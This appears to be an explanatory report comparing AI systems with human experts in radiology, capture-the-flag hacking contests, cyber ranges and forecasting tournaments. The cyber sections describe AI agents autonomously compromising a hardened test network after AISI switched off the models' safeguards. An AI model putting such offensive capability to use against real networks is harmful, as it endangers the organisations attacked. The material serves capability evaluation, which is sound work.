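In the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, open models and models built for medicine did worse than the leading general models. These lower-scoring models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. But two specialised systems announced in 2026 beat general models by wide margins.

The first is Harrison.ai's Harrison.Rad 1.5, a system that reads X-rays and mammograms and drafts reports. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on about 6.5 million imaging studies and testing it on a simulation of an examination that British radiologists take to qualify. It was the only system to reach the pass standard. Harrison.ai ran this test on its own product, which is not approved for use with patients.

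Outside evaluations of the previous version give some support to the company's claims. In a study with radiologists from three hospital groups, every reader preferred its reports to those of the other models, including Gemini 2.5. But in a 2025 challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, evaluators found only 65.4% of its reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

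The other system, Neuro-VL, interprets brain scans. Zhao, Rao and colleagues trained it on nearly a million studies, each with a radiologist's report, from about 450,000 patients at Michigan Medicine. Their paper, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), compares it with GPT-5.4 on 17 groups of questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what had caused it. Neuro-VL did better on 16 of them, and its average score was 15.9 points higher. Its accuracy on children's scans was 89.2%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4.

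Neuro-VL was also harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues showed both models normal scans but worded the question as though there were an abnormality in a particular place. Neuro-VL avoided inventing a serious problem 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 51.4% of the time, down from 87.7% when the wording was neutral. The researchers had included corrections of false assumptions in Neuro-VL's training, so its advantage may come as much from that training as from interpreting scans better.

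The same comparison helps explain the apparent conflict with Radiology's Last Exam, because some specialised medical models in this comparison did worse than general models, even on medical images. NeuroVFM, an earlier model for brain scans, averaged 23.0 points less than Neuro-VL and about 7 points less than GPT-5.4. The open medical models MedGemma and LLaVA-Med also trailed Neuro-VL by more than the general model Gemma 4 did.

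Neuro-VL's success probably depends on both its data and its training. Hospital scans are mostly private, so companies that train general models on the internet have few of them. Access to these scans is a better-protected advantage than BloombergGPT had, but it was not enough for NeuroVFM. Zhao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL on a further 970,000 examples of questions and answers about scans, which prepared it for the kind of test used to evaluate it.

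The breadth of the test also matters, because a general model loses less when the subject changes. The first version of Radiology's Last Exam covered most of the body, and nearly half of its cases were CT scans, which Harrison.Rad was not built to read. Only a minority of the cases would have fallen within Neuro-VL's field. The second version also penalizes confident mistakes, whereas a plain accuracy score counts a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance the same, so a model that always answers will look better on plain accuracy.

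Zhao and colleagues built both Neuro-VL and the questions used to test it, which could have favored their model. They reduced this risk by including 24 public datasets from outside their hospital and by publishing the model for others to check. But GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model when the results appeared in November 2026, so Neuro-VL's lead over current general models may be smaller. The results also don't show that Neuro-VL reads scans better than radiologists do. For the reports and many of the questions, a radiologist's answer was treated as correct, so the model was marked wrong whenever it disagreed.

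## Can human hackers still beat AI in security competitions?

The best human teams could still beat AI in hacking competitions in 2025, mostly because they solved the last few challenges that AI teams missed. The comparison became harder in 2026 because many of the strongest teams were using AI themselves. In December 2026, two general models broke into a well-defended test network without human help. Their success makes a large remaining human advantage unlikely, although they weren't competing against people.

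### How a CTF is scored

In a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, teams solve hacking puzzles to recover hidden strings of text called flags. Most CTFs give every team the same puzzles and a fixed amount of time. Each correct flag earns points, harder puzzles are worth more, and speed often breaks ties.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, give the formula that a student-run contest called CSAW uses for this part of its score:

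S = 100 × Σ(wᵢsᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of points for challenge i, and sᵢ is 1 if the team submitted the right flag and 0 otherwise, so partial progress on a challenge earns no points. Suppose ten challenges are worth 300 points each and two harder ones are worth 1,000 each. A team that solves only the ten easier ones scores 100 × 3,000/5,000 = 60.

This format suits AI agents, models that use tools and choose their own next steps. The goal is explicit, and a computer can check each flag immediately. Under this formula, a wrong flag also carries no penalty, unlike a confident wrong diagnosis in Radiology's Last Exam. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on one attempt would have an 89% chance of solving it in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent may repeat the same mistake. Organisers usually write new puzzles for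 each event, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

### The first contests, in 2025

On 14–16 March 2025, the research group Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, held a contest between AI agents and human teams. The agents worked without human help, and everyone had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 of them. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists seven agents, four of which solved 19. Both put the best agent 20th in an event with 403 registered teams.

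Only 158 of those teams solved any challenges, so the best agent finished in the top 13% of active teams rather than the top 5%. But Hack The Box counted 19 human teams that solved all 20 challenges. These must be the 19 teams that finished ahead of the best agent, so the agent beat every human team that missed a challenge.

The choice of challenges probably helped the agents. Every challenge involved cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and entrants could solve them all on their own computers. The organisers had aimed for a difficulty at which one of Palisade's earlier agents would solve about half. The top human teams still kept pace with the agents. Players told Petrov and Volkov that they knew the standard techniques from years of competing, much as chess masters recognise familiar positions.

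People did much better a week later in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied contest. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and placed 859th among the 3,994 teams that solved at least one. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine. Palisade had not built its own agents to do this, and its best one solved only five challenges. Some of the human lead therefore came from gaps in the agents' software rather than weaker reasoning.

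Anthropic reports that Claude solved no challenges at the most difficult events, PlaidCTF and the April 2025 qualifier for DEF CON's CTF, which attracts many of the world's best teams. In June it entered an Airbnb event for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days, and it finished 39th.

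GPT-5 came closer to the elite teams later that year. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes its entry in three contests, with a person pasting in some of the challenges and any error messages. At the hardest, ASIS CTF, GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams, one place behind the team then ranked third in the world and one place ahead of the team ranked seventh. This result doesn't show that GPT-5 is as good as either team in general, because a world ranking reflects many events and a team may not send all its best players to each one.

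GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one cryptography challenge that only 8% of teams solved. The fastest human team took 25 minutes and the median was nearly six hours, but the clock for human teams started when the organisers published the challenge, so their times include any spent on other puzzles or asleep.

### What did the 3.2-fold lead at NeuroGrid mean?

Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison, NeuroGrid, on 20–23 November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares the 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The AI teams included people who supervised the agents, so the contest was between people with AI and people without it. Its results can't show how well the agents would have done alone.

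The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 in the top quarter of each group, 2.3 in the top tenth, and 1.69 in the top 5%.

Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure by dividing the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaging the ratios. This method can make a lead look larger than it is. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. By a simpler measure, which seems to leave out teams that solved nothing, NeuroGrid's AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

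One human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. This is weaker evidence of human superiority than it sounds, because there were eight times as many human teams. If all 1,078 teams had been equally good, a human team would still have won 89% of the time (958/1,078). It is more telling that every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, although here too, far more human teams were trying.

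The AI teams' advantage was 2.40 times on the easiest challenges, 3.89 times on medium ones and 2.97 times on hard ones. Among the top 5%, they also solved challenges about four times as fast. Across the whole field, Hack The Box reports that the AI teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower.

Hack The Box concludes that creativity remains a human strength and that companies should train staff in both security and AI. It sells that training, so its counts of solved challenges deserve more weight than its advice. Entrants also chose whether to compete with AI, and those who did may already have been more skilled.

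### People, agents and both on the same challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison at a 24-hour university CTF with 95 players and 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. The 41 players who joined the study could use an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models. Most were undergraduates, and only three rated themselves highly enough to count as security experts.

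The researchers also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, each running on three of the Claude models. The strongest agent was a security company's private system. The table shows some of the results.

| Contestant | Points |
|---|---:|
| Private agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some human help | 5,700 |
| Private agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,900 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,600 |
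| Private agent with Claude Opus 4.1 | 4,300 |
| Private agent with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1,100 |

Without human help, the best agent would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours and using $95 of computation. The private agent's performance collapsed with Haiku, which shows that its scaffold couldn't compensate for a weak model. Building an agent for CTFs didn't guarantee an advantage either. With Sonnet 4.5, the general coding assistant Claude Code solved 11 challenges, while two research agents designed for CTFs solved seven and three. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to tools. Claude Code could install and run whatever it needed, but the research agents' restricted tools couldn't handle some unexpected problems.

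Reverse engineering was the only category where people had a higher solve rate than the agents, by about ten percentage points. But the agents' rate is an average across all 12 combinations of agent and model, including the weak ones. The best agent solved two of the three reverse-engineering challenges, so the result doesn't show that people were better than the best AI at reverse engineering.

Players used the assistant less carefully than they had intended. Before the contest, most said they wanted to understand code before running it. But they typically ran the assistant's suggestion and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. Many did little more than pass messages between the model and the computer, which an autonomous agent can do by itself.

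Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Knowledge of security also helped, especially when players supplied information the model lacked. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, part of the useful expertise was noticing a fact and recognising that it mattered.

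After the contest, the private agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and helped it solve two. In one, the agent had kept trying to open a program with a graphical interface on a computer without a display. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look more widely. The extra points would have put the agent in first place.

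The agent with human help outscored both the agent alone and every human team, but this doesn't establish synergy, because the developers knew which challenges to work on and the agent got another chance at them. To measure the value of the human help, the researchers would need to give the agent the same extra time without it. The "human" teams were also not a pure human baseline, since many players had the Claude assistant.

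Easy, medium and hard challenges were worth 300, 500 and 1,000 points, so the 800-point gain must have come from one easy and one medium challenge. By the same arithmetic, the agent had originally failed one hard challenge, three medium ones and an easy one, so its failures were not confined to the challenges the organisers considered hardest.

### Who was still competing without AI in 2026?

By 2026, some contests could no longer separate the leading teams by score. At picoCTF, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge. A year earlier, teams ranked 6th to 50th had solved 81% of the hard ones. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider AI the most plausible cause, although they could not see which solutions had used it.

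The paper also reports signs that higher scores did not mean faster learning. Before AI tools became widely available, 84% of players who returned for a second contest improved their position relative to the field. After 2023, only 41% did. This could mean that players were learning less, but a relative position also becomes harder to improve when everyone else gets better.

Many of the strongest teams used agents. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had registered at least one agent. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025, though the organisers had also changed the challenges.

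Accounts registered to agents submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but people may have used AI to find some of the flags they submitted from their own accounts. Xi and colleagues note that in contests that allow AI, a flag alone can't show whether the model or the person did the work. Their contest therefore awards points only to teams that hand over their conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions.

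An AI entrant competed directly against people at Codegate, an international contest held in Seoul on 23–24 July 2026. It finished 18th in the general division of the final, according to the Korean news report 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. Observers judged that it still fell short of human strategy on complex problems. This is the most recent of these contests in which human teams clearly beat a named AI entrant, but the result reflects one model and its scaffold, not the best that AI could do that month.

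A team from the South Korean company AUTOCRYPT won the Car Hacking Village CTF, a side contest at the DEF CON convention in August 2026, which had more than 80 teams (Walford, 2026, *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*). We don't know how much AI the teams used, so we can't count this as a win for people over AI.

Other organisers have made building agents part of the contest. South Korea's 2026 AI hacking-defence competition attracted 260 teams, and its finalists had to design agents that analysed and solved security tasks on their own (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). Success there still requires expertise, including expertise in building and directing AI.

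### From puzzles to whole networks

A CTF challenge usually isolates one problem, while a cyber range is a simulated computer network where a contestant has to link many steps into a complete attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test what models could do without human help.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier cyber ranges, has 32 steps and simulates a small, weakly defended company. Human professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten.

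AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

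GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the headline figure of five hours presumably refers to a faster run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes important differences between the test and a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. The network was small, and some standard Windows protections were off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions make Zero Energy a poor guide to how often the models would succeed against a real company with a good security team. They matter less to whether AI can sustain a long, unfamiliar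 hacking task, which it evidently can.

### Does the elite human lead still hold?

Elite human teams stayed ahead of AI in the number of challenges solved for longer than they did in speed, partly because of how CTFs rank strong contestants. If every good team solves the easier challenges, the remaining few decide the order. In March 2025, the best AI agent finished behind 19 human teams because it left one challenge unsolved.

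Small error rates also add up over a long challenge, as they do over a long chess game. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a ten-step challenge about 60% of the time, but a 50-step one only about 8% of the time. A good human player can notice a dead end and start again, whereas agents in Tang and colleagues' study often kept repeating an approach that had failed. This could also explain why Claude started quickly at the Airbnb event and then stalled for a long time. Other failures occurred because the agent lacked a tool or couldn't interact with the necessary program.

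The Zero Energy results suggest that the newest models no longer have much trouble recovering from mistakes. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that usually got stuck after a mistake would be very unlikely to succeed in all 12 runs.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top "Elite" tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the hard challenges and 14% of the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what is hard for AI. An unsolved Elite challenge is evidence of a human advantage only if people can solve it under similar conditions.

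The last clear human wins, at NeuroGrid and Codegate, came before GPT-6.2 Astra. A lead of four challenges in November 2025 is weak evidence that people would still beat a model that can work productively for 15 hours. Organisers could test this by entering the newest models, without human help, in an elite CTF with new challenges against top teams that agree not to use AI. They may struggle to recruit those teams, since many of the best players now use AI agents when they compete.

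## Can expert forecasters still beat AI?

In mid-2025, professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems. By summer 2026, tests no longer showed a clear difference between the two on questions that resolve within a few months, although a few individual professionals still ranked above every AI system. These results are easier to interpret than those of the same year's hacking contests, because one organiser has repeatedly given the same new questions to a team of human experts and a team of AI systems.

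### How Metaculus compares professionals with bots

That organiser is Metaculus, a forecasting website. It recruits ten professional forecasters, or Pros, largely for their records on the site, and compares them with ten bots, programs that submit forecasts automatically. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round. Between January and mid-April, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, which Metaculus picked at random. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

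A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. If b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability the Pros gave it, the bots' head-to-head score is

S = 100 × ln(b / h).

A score of 0 means both teams gave the outcome the same probability, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +40.5.

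| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The mid-2025 score means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 41% where the Pros gave 50%. In spring 2026, they gave it about 1% less. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed gradually or suddenly.

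Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer round, so there is almost no sign of a difference between the teams. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its rough interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, is wider, so the Pros could still be several points better or worse. The change between the two rounds was well within the range of chance (p = 0.784).

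### Why did most Pros still rank above every bot?

The human forecasters look much stronger in the individual results for spring. On a leaderboard of the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and only two bots beat the tenth. This seems hard to reconcile with a near-tie between the teams.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. On the individual scale, which compares each forecaster with all the others, the ninth Pro averaged 20.57 points per question and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49. Metaculus also ranked forecasters by total points, which counted against bots that missed questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16, higher than six of the Pros' averages, but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions, though it might not have kept up that average on the rest.

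Combining forecasts also seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. Against the Pro team, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Taking the median helps when forecasters make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. But each Pro could see the other nine Pros' forecasts and discuss them in comments, so each Pro's own forecast probably already contained some of the group's knowledge. The individual leaderboard therefore compares bots working alone with experts who could share information.

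The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The example of the 80% and 70% forecasts shows how this can happen. If 80% is exactly right, the Pros win by 13.4 points four times out of five and lose by 40.5 points the rest of the time, so their average lead is only 0.8 × 13.4 − 0.2 × 40.5 = 2.6 points.

By summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros held six of the top ten places, down from nine. Adding more bots to the team did not help. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, probably because the weaker bots moved the median away from the better forecasts.

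### Which questions suit the bots?

Metaculus also broke the head-to-head scores down by type of question.

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

In spring the bots were ahead only on numeric questions, such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones, so these differences could easily be noise, and Metaculus warns against giving them much weight.

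If the numeric lead is real, some of it may come from the way people and bots enter their answers. A numeric forecast is a probability distribution. A bot can calculate one in code and submit it directly, but a person has to shape it by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers took advantage of this on questions with whole-number answers, such as the number of aircraft deliveries. Their bots put no probability between the whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving the forecasts. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

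A more general explanation for the bots' improvement is that they can do far more research. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A year earlier, he thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because they don't have time for analysis, so their better judgment matters less against a system that can do the analysis.

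On these questions, human experts also have few chances to know something the bots don't, because both sides work almost entirely from public information. But some bots still can't open certain web pages that people read easily. De Neufville says that bots can also be overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections, though people make these mistakes too.

The human forecasts may not be purely human either. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If some of the Pros did so, the test partly compared AI-assisted people with AI alone, and it still found no clear human lead.

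### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, produced a similar result, though less directly. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but that test used questions whose answers were already known. In July 2026, the institute reported parity for several systems on its live leaderboard, including Cassi's and systems from xAI (p-values of 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (0.14).

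Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half, market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results for those questions, and Cassi's system had also moved ahead on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

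The people and the AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, while the AI entries answered questions from other rounds. The institute therefore has to adjust for the possibility that one group's questions were harder.

For market questions, it does this by subtracting the market's own Brier score. On the 57 of the superforecasters' market questions that had resolved by August, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. Their adjusted score is

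0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

Cassi's system has a slightly better adjusted score of −0.0220 (lower is better). Forecasters who faced hard questions are not at a disadvantage, as long as those questions were equally hard for the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically.

This method is sensible, but it assumes that prediction markets were equally accurate in both periods. If they became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, the comparison understates the AI systems' skill because they were measured against a harder benchmark, and if the markets became less accurate, it overstates that skill. Dominus did check whether the mix of easy and uncertain questions had favoured the superforecasters, and correcting for it moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

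Comparing ForecastBench market scores from different dates can also be misleading. The benchmark adds the average difficulty of its current market questions back in before converting the result to its 100-point index. As the questions became harder, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, one point above the superforecasters.

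### Could the AI systems just be copying the market?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and critics suspect that AI systems rely on it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model could score well by staying close to those prices without being able to forecast.

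Dominus compared how ForecastBench's own simple models did on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so on average the models' own reasoning made the forecasts worse. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

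Copying prices alone can't explain the parity result, however. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than copying the supplied price would have, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 more. A system with search tools could look up the newer price on the day its forecast was due, but copying that price would still score only 72.26. The superforecasters also saw the older prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasons. Both the superforecasters and Cassi's system seem to have improved on the supplied price, though neither margin remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 527 entries.

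The newer price may still explain why Cassi's system came out ahead. A forecaster who copies the price gains about 1.3 points by using the newer one instead of the ten-day-old one, which is more than the system's one-point lead. But nobody outside Cassi knows what information its system used for each forecast.

Good Judgment has other evidence that people can see where a market is wrong. It describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but did not improve on it. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast fell below 90% at one point. The superforecasters were right, but one such win is weak evidence. A 92% forecast for an event that happens receives a Brier penalty of only (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064, while a forecast of certainty would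 have received a penalty of 1 if the cut had not come.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (November 2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket across 16 elections, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four did. That could reflect four separate good judgments or a single one about the national mood. The result shows that people could still beat a prediction market in late 2026, but no AI system took part, so it doesn't show whether they could beat AI.

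### An old baseline and short questions

Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts are old and that the forecasters didn't work in teams. It also doubts that ForecastBench's market questions test much judgment. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can approach with a sports database.

The institute accepts that the age of its human forecasts is a problem. In July it warned that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that they fit parity between humans and AI better than an AI lead. It also promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but had apparently published no results from it by early December.

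Until it does, the Metaculus test is the better answer to these objections. Its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots, in the same weeks, and could talk to each other. They had three days for each question, while the bots had to forecast in the last hour and a half before the question closed. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus in July as evidence that people still led by a large margin. That was true of the results up to mid-2025, but Metaculus published the much closer spring result in September.

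Both tests are limited to short horizons. All the spring questions on Metaculus resolved by May 2026, so they can't show whether people or AI would do better at forecasting events several years away. But this is not evidence that people keep a lead on such events, especially given how poorly Tetlock's political experts did.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes facing this uncertainty when he asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who supports the campaign for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but he admits it is awkward to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenge his views.

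### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete individually on about 50 questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the human forecaster benshindel with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places at that point. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

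These standings are weaker evidence than the team tests. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who finishes first, and de Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. Two bots were in both top tens, but Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to about 40th by then. The Cups do show that bots can now compete for first place, which would have been surprising a year earlier.

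The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple tools. They argue that such events are partly random and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander disagrees with them on much else but says he has found no decisive reply. The Metaculus scores can't yet show whether they are right, because a bot team that has just drawn level would have the same scores whether it was about to pull ahead or had stopped improving.

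### How much does specialisation add?

Most of the leading AI forecasters are scaffolds around general models. Alexander asked one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It used three subagents (copies of the model with separate tasks), cited 212 sources, and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though this agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right. The FutureSearch forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

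Metaculus measures the value of scaffolds by entering more than 60 simple bots of its own. Each runs an internet search, gives the results to a language model with the same prompt of about 30 lines, repeats this five times and combines the answers. In early 2025, one of these bots, using OpenAI's o1, won the tournament. In spring 2026, purpose-built bots took the top ten places. Metaculus's best bot, using GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173 and was its only one in the top 20.

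This is the reverse of what happened in competitive programming, where a general model soon made OpenAI's contest scaffold unnecessary. One reason may be that developers can switch a forecasting scaffold to a newer model as soon as one appears, so the specialised systems improve along with general models. This also makes the ranking a poor measure of the scaffolds themselves, because outside developers could upgrade their bots during the season while Metaculus left its own unchanged. Of the ten best-placed developers who answered Metaculus's survey, nine were using GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in Metaculus's best bot.

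Giving the same model more time to reason also made a large difference. With high reasoning effort, the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other bots, compared with 4.6 at the standard setting. More reasoning helped in all eight such pairs, and it required no special knowledge of forecasting. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots, so building a good scaffold doesn't seem to require a large company either.

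Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, though only with the right model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The six-month figure is an informed guess. If it is roughly right, a user who waited six months would get about the same accuracy without the scaffold, though scaffolds would probably have improved by then too.

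### Where AI forecasters are weak or untested

Almost all the evidence for parity comes from questions about whether something will happen or what a number will be, but people making decisions often need a conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was working on a new test.

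Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a decision-maker cares about. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is bad before an election, that Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good, and that the economy then stays the same whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%.

After a Republican win it is only 25%. Both forecasts are correct, but the election result does not affect the economy. The bad economy helped the Democrats win and then continued.

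An AI forecaster could try to separate cause from coincidence by making forecasts for every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a program. The result would still be wrong if the list left out an important condition, and nobody can rerun a real election to check. The institute's answer is to test AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see what difference it makes. The test would show whether a system can distinguish cause from coincidence, though success in Freeciv would not guarantee success in politics.

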